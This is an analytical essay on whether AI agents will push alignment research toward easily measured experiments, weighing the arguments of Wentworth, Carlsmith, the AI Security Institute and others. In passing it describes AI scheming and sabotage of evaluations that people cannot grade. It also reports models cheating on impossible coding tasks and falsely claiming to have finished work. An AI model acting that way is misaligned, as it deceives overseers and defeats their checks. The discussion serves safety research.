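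The second explanation is that people flinch from hard problems. Carol starts on the same problem as Alice and notices that researchers may never learn that anything went wrong if someone tampers with the sensors they rely on. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns within seconds to something easier. Afterwards she finds a reason for switching. One that Wentworth lists is that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which will then solve the harder problems.

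The essay's selection argument, which is not about AI tools, becomes stronger if agents help Bob more than Alice. Suppose 1,000 people like each of them enter the field, and funders renew a grant only if the researcher has something to show. Researchers like Alice have a 40 per cent chance at each renewal, and those like Bob have 60 per cent. After three renewals, 64 Alices and 216 Bobs remain, so Alices make up 23 per cent of the field. If agents raise the Bobs' chance to 90 per cent and leave the Alices' unchanged, 729 Bobs remain and the Alices' share falls to 8 per cent, so the field moves towards experiments even though nobody has changed subject.

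Wentworth assumes that the field is looking in the wrong place and refers readers elsewhere for the case against particular research agendas. His essay therefore explains how a field could go wrong more than it shows that this one has. He concedes that under his selection model the easy problems might be the right ones. Carol may also be right that better AI will help, even if she flinched and her reason is a rationalisation.

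He makes an exception for people who can make some progress on a hard problem. They do not flinch from it, and he has met some, mostly physicists. He wants the field to recruit researchers with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and to let them form a community largely separate from the current one. By this reasoning, agents would weaken the streetlight effect for Alice if they gave her a way to start on a hard problem, for instance by building small models with planted secrets for her to study.

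### Experiments that measure the wrong thing

Even researchers who are happy to run experiments need to know what those experiments measure. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave an example from neuroscience. Sources disagreed about how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a signalling chemical after releasing it, with some giving about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The commenter thought the shorter figure came from timing how quickly the chemical left the gap between two cells and assuming that reabsorption had removed it, when most of it had drifted away.

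Someone who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers and conclude that the answer depends on the method. She would need to notice that one of them does not measure reabsorption, which more data would not reveal because neither measurement is faulty. Similarly, an agent could confirm over four hundred runs that a model gives false answers at a steady rate, when the model had misunderstood the question and nobody had checked. The commenter expected some published alignment experiments to have this kind of flaw, but did not know which ones.

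Carlsmith replied that this was not conceptual research in his sense, because someone could test the suggestion that the chemical drifts away. He agreed that experimental science takes a great deal of conceptual thinking, but he expected companies to make AI good at that thinking, since they will want AI to do biology and other sciences. The commenter answered that a person can check an error an AI points out, but cannot check its assurance that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought this problem was no worse in alignment than elsewhere, since someone who asks an AI for a more efficient model design also cannot tell what it failed to suggest.

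His reply is a fair answer to the claim that alignment is special, but a weaker one to the worry about reallocation, because other sciences would also suffer if their experiments multiplied while fewer people asked what the experiments measured. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, an essay on which research to give to AI, gives a similar example from interpretability a few years ago. Researchers could use a method to explain 40 to 60 per cent of what a model was doing in some behaviour, by a standard measure of reconstruction, and the results looked interesting. But the things they cared about may have been in the last 1 per cent. Nobody had cheated or made a mistake, and the field corrected itself partly because other researchers objected. The essay warns that the likely product is "a bunch of slop" if AI speeds up only the experimental part of such work.

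Attempts to study the field itself face a similar problem. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) responds to the complaint that it offers no paper counts, interviews or surveys by arguing that people must understand the underlying disagreements before they can judge whether a count captures them. This is a convenient answer for a paper without data, but the changing categories in the yearly lists of safety research support it.

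### When ease changes what seems worth studying

AI may also change how researchers decide which questions deserve their time. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, separate three stages of science: producing ideas, choosing which to pursue, and accepting some as knowledge. They think AI may have its deepest and least examined effect on the second stage.

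Scientists usually choose which questions to pursue by criteria they have never written down. An idea should be plausible, interesting and practical to test, fit the evidence, and perhaps unify or explain several things at once. The philosopher C. S. Peirce thought that the money and labour needed to test hypotheses would override every other consideration. When AI reduces that labour, many questions that once took too much work become feasible, which Ting and colleagues find exciting. But they worry that unwritten criteria can change without anyone deciding to change them, until people judge a question important because AI makes it easy to study.

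When AI speeds up some tasks, a researcher can reorder her work without any drift in her criteria. Suppose she scores a definition of "deceptive" at 10 for importance and expects it to take 20 weeks, and scores a sweep at 2 and expects it to take 8 weeks. The definition is worth 0.5 a week and the sweep 0.25, so she works on the definition. If an agent cuts the sweep to one week, the sweep is worth 2 a week, and by her own standards she should run it first. She can still do the definition afterward. Drift begins when she raises the sweep's importance from 2 to 6 because everyone around her is running sweeps, or lowers the definition's to 3 because nobody is talking about it. She runs the sweep in both cases, so they look the same from the outside.

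*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* calls this kind of drift the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure, disregard the rest, and eventually assume that the rest does not exist. The paper distinguishes "demand-pull", where people ask what a field needs and build tools for it, from "technology-push", where they start with a powerful tool and look for problems that suit it. It judges that science now uses AI almost entirely in the technology-push way. Its main evidence is the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, which is only a correlation. The paper is about the natural sciences, and it exempts mathematics from its argument because a computer can verify a mathematical result in seconds.

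The history of astronomy also gives a reason to worry less. Two decades ago, some astronomers dismissed colleagues who relied on computer simulations, arguing that real theory meant solving equations by hand. Astronomers now accept simulations as a normal part of the subject, with known limits, and Ting and colleagues think AI may follow the same path. Their argument came out of a workshop discussion, and they offer no data on whether astronomers' criteria have changed. The drift remains a plausible worry, but nobody has measured it.

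### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith expects that building a superintelligence safely will take some conceptual research, but he would first aim for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. That AI could then do the remaining work much faster than people can. He would start by having AI do empirical research, because experiments let people see whether it is doing the work well. He would then use that automated labour to improve the methods for checking other kinds of alignment research.

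Carlsmith gives several examples of what AI labour could do. Agents could insert deliberate errors into philosophical arguments and measure how often human judges with AI help catch them. They could train a model on the easiest physics problems and test it on harder ones, as evidence of how it would do on a third, still harder level that nobody can grade. They could also examine a model's internals for signs of whether it is trying to do the task as intended. Carlsmith suspects that most of the work needed to automate conceptual research is experimental work of this sort.

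If Carlsmith is right, a researcher who stops working on the definition of "deceptive" to run oversight experiments may be bringing a good definition closer. Wentworth lists this hope among Carol's rationalisations. Carlsmith's version is more specific, since he describes what researchers should do in the meantime, and the experiments could show that the plan is failing. For instance, if judges with AI help missed most of the planted errors, nobody should trust them to grade new philosophy.

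The plan depends on the AI systems not scheming, that is, not deliberately misleading people to gain power. A scheming model could do well on every level that people can grade and then sabotage the next. But another commenter pointed out that the physics test could fail without any scheming. A model that learns from human ratings might learn to do good alignment research, or it might learn to do research that looks good to people. These are the same on the first two levels, where people judge well, and differ only on the level that people cannot grade. People therefore cannot tell from good results on the first two levels which one the model has learned.

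Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that business plans and cancer drugs are also hard to judge in advance, which gives AI developers strong commercial reasons to learn how to train AI on such tasks. One commenter doubted that developers need to learn this. An investor could give an AI $100,000 and promise it a reward if she can later withdraw $1 billion and a year of legal checks finds nothing improper. She would not have to judge the AI's plan, because she could wait to see whether the money arrives. Alignment researchers cannot wait for the result if failure means that an AI system has taken control. Carlsmith accepts that this comfort is limited, particularly for research that resembles philosophy.

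### Errors that nobody catches

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the AI Security Institute, is the fullest reply to plans like Carlsmith's. It concludes that even if agents were not scheming and honestly did the research they were trained to do, they could produce a convincing but wrong assessment that the next model is safe.

Researchers cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does any. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the model they care about. That judgement has no clear criteria, and a whole field can get such judgements wrong. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led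 them to give it up. Physicists could correct their mistake through later experiments, but a mistake in alignment might be discovered only through a disaster.

Researchers can also go wrong when they combine evidence, even if every study is sound. Suppose five studies each support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all five mislead only once in 100,000 cases. But if all five assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use, and that assumption has a one-in-ten chance of being false, all five could mislead in about one case in ten. More studies from agents that share the same training would add evidence, but not much independent evidence.

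Human researchers make these errors too, but the paper gives reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval leaves some errors behind, and agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Errors are already common on difficult tasks. The paper cites developers' figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. The paper acknowledges that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so its case depends on what happens as the work gets harder to verify.

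The paper lists deciding how to divide effort among research directions as a task that is hard to supervise. If that is right, people cannot rely on agents to correct a drift towards easy problems, because nobody could train an agent on reliable judgements of where the effort should go. The paper does not conclude that people should stop automating alignment research, but calls for more research on training agents to do well on tasks that people judge badly. Carlsmith wants the automated experiments to study something similar, and the disagreement is over how far they will get.

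### The view that most of the work is experimental

Some people defend experiments without any such plan. In a 2022 online discussion, one contributor wrote that the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover was empirical, measured by either hours or credit for the result. She was sceptical of most theory in alignment, except for the work of one group, which she disclosed was founded by her husband. She thought early writers had done a great service by describing the problem, but that attempts to solve it by theory had been worth much less.

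She also thought critics judged experimental papers by the wrong standard. A paper on training models to criticise each other's answers may teach readers nothing new about alignment, but the team that wrote it has learned how to do something that could become important when models are more capable, and others can build on its methods. On this view, an AI agent that finishes the twentieth experiment sooner has helped, even if the experiment has no new idea.

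Another participant replied that five years of empirical alignment research had produced a lot of progress in AI capabilities and almost none in alignment. That judgement covered the period before 2022, when researchers had far fewer examples of misbehaviour to study. Agents have since reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, so the claim would be harder to defend now, at least for failures that already have tests.

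The defender of experiments conceded that much empirical safety work was less exciting than it could be, because the people doing it did not share her view of the problem and studied difficulties she thought were less central. Her argument therefore supports experiments by people who have chosen the right questions. If AI agents lead researchers to choose questions by how easily an agent can answer them, more experiments would not be the progress she had in mind.

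### Paying for judgement

Africa argues instead that if AI can carry out well-specified studies cheaply, people who can specify good studies become more valuable. He thinks most of his team's agendas are held up by a lack of formalisation, and he reports that three of the five include an explicit statement that the right precise questions have not yet been found. He advises funders to stop paying for the capacity to implement studies, to fund formalisation and open-ended technical work, and to invest heavily in researchers with good judgement and in tools that multiply their output.

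Suppose one person needs a month to turn a vague worry into a precise question, and another needs a month to test it. A funder with ten posts does best with five of each, who answer five questions a month. If agents let one person test twenty questions a month, the funder does better with nine people writing questions and one testing them, who answer nine. A funder who responded to the faster tests by hiring ten testers would get no answers, because there would be no questions to test.

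The example assumes that the funder can find nine people who write good questions. Wentworth's Alice understood her problem better after a few months but still had nothing to show, so she would look much like someone with no talent for the work. Ting and colleagues suggest that scientists who hand all the problem-solving to AI may lose the expertise they need to find problems. If researchers learn what makes a good question by running many bad experiments, a funder who stops paying for implementation may save money now but have fewer senior people in ten years.

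Africa says his advice holds only if the bottleneck is formalisation rather than execution, and if AI does not take over much of the judgement within eighteen months. He adds that new ways of checking claims about alignment, such as tools that quickly derive testable predictions from a definition, could make formalisation much easier to automate. He has low confidence in several of his recommendations, including one to test new models on these skills. The advice also warrants some caution because it raises the value of his own team's core function, strategic judgement, though this does not affect the arithmetic of the ten posts.

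Because safety research trailed capabilities research most in the quality of its feedback, the forecaster who rated ten research areas urged people to turn more safety problems into ones with a score to improve. They could, for example, train models with deliberate faults or build simulated contests between attackers and defenders for AI control. The forecaster also advised researchers to consider spending their own time on conceptual thinking and on working out how AI might cause harm, and to leave engineering to AI.

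Time spent on one of these recommendations is time not spent on the other. A good simulated contest might take a researcher months to build, and it will then draw her colleagues and their agents to work on whatever it scores. The recommendations are compatible if producing the score is itself the conceptual work, as when someone works out what a test for concealed knowledge would have to detect. But a researcher can also follow the first recommendation by scoring something that was already easy to count, which does little to draw work toward problems that are hard to measure.

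### Parallel and serial problems

The number of agents matters as well as their skill. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* calls research parallel if people can make progress on many parts at once without needing much from one another. Work on AI control and the psychology of models is mostly parallel, since a new project can start without waiting for the others. Research is serial if the rest of the work must wait until someone overcomes a central obstacle that nobody understands well enough to split up. The essay's examples of serial research include most theoretical work on what intelligence is.

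Suppose two research programmes would each take one person 100 weeks. The first consists of 95 weeks of separate one-week experiments and 5 weeks of steps that must happen in order. With 95 agents that work at a person's pace, the experiments take one week and the whole programme takes six. The second consists of 95 weeks of steps that must happen in order and 5 weeks of separate one-week experiments, so the same agents take 96 weeks. Using a million agents would not shorten either programme much, because nearly all the remaining work must happen in order.

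Agents may work faster than people as well as in greater numbers, which would shorten the serial steps too, but only if agents can do those steps. A hundred agents can also try a hundred different ideas on the same obstacle at once. Mathematicians have benefited from this because a proof checker can pick out the attempt that worked. No such checker exists for definitions of "deceptive", so a researcher has to judge them, and that judging becomes the serial step.

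The essay distinguishes whether a problem divides into independent pieces from how long each piece takes. Researchers can build many high-quality datasets in parallel, but each one takes a long time, so agents that can manage only short tasks will not help much. AI helps early with problems that divide into short, independent pieces, as experimental sweeps do and alignment theory mostly does not.

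AI companies may add to the imbalance. The essay predicts that they will control most of the AI labour when agents first become able to automate alignment research, and that they will find it easier to assign agents to problems their own staff understand. Its extreme example is a world where the best route to alignment turns out to be infra-Bayesianism, an unusual mathematical theory of how agents should reason under uncertainty. A company would be very unlikely to devote its whole automated research budget to that, so people would have to choose between the best direction and the closest one a company would support. The essay suggests that human researchers probably already choose their topics in much this way.

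### What the disagreement depends on

Much of this dispute is about facts, including whether conceptual and empirical work are complements, meaning that neither can easily replace the other. In the forty-hour example, progress fell only when they were complements. The two figures for reabsorption fit that case, since no number of measurements could replace the missing idea. The August trial fits the opposite case, because its agents reduced deception, according to several measures, without anyone settling what deception is.

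Researchers could estimate how often each case occurs by taking a hundred published experiments on deception, asking people who work on definitions what each should have measured, and having agents run the corrected versions. If five of the conclusions changed, the field could probably keep running experiments before its concepts are settled, but if fifty changed, many of the extra experiments would be wasted until someone clarified the concepts. The result would depend on whom they asked, because experts disagree about the definitions.

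It is also unclear whether success on problems with a score carries over to problems without one. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also did not test whether their improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Benchmark tasks also become too easy as models improve, so someone has to select new ones for each model.

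Some evidence could come from questions that researchers could once only argue about but can now test, such as parts of scalable oversight. An evaluator could give AI judges only the proposals and arguments available at the time and check whether the judges preferred the ones that later experiments supported. The judges' training data would have to exclude any account of those experiments, which rules out most of the obvious cases. A good result would support Carlsmith's plan, but it would not cover the problems that never become testable, which worry the AI Security Institute's researchers most.

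Whether the shift helps the hardest problems also depends on how much time is left. Suppose a researcher can either work directly on a conceptual problem for all the remaining years or first spend two years on experiments that speed up her conceptual work. If four years remain and the experiments double her speed, both choices produce the same amount of conceptual work, because two years at double speed produce as much as four at the old speed. In general, if the experiments take d years and multiply her speed by m, doing them first produces more conceptual work only if more than d × m ÷ (m − 1) years remain.

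| Gain in conceptual speed after two years of experiments | Years that must remain for the experiments to pay off |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | More than 6 |
| 2 times | More than 4 |
| 3 times | More than 3 |
| 10 times | More than about 2.2 |

The larger the gain, the less time needs to be left for the indirect route to be worthwhile. Agents that finish the experiments in six months instead of two years would cut every figure in the table to a quarter. The table leaves out the risk that the faster conceptual work contains errors nobody catches. It also treats one researcher's choice as the whole field's, although different people can pursue both routes.

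Estimates of when AI could automate research differ by years. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* takes a forecasting model's estimate of when AI could replace a leading company's programmers and assumes that replacing alignment researchers is about as hard, an assumption it calls naive. This gives a date of around 2031, some years later than company leaders' forecasts for full automation of AI research. Carlsmith argues that if AI speeds up capabilities research while alignment research still depends on human work, people will run out of time unless they slow the development of more capable systems. He thinks slowing down would remain extremely important even if alignment research were successfully automated.
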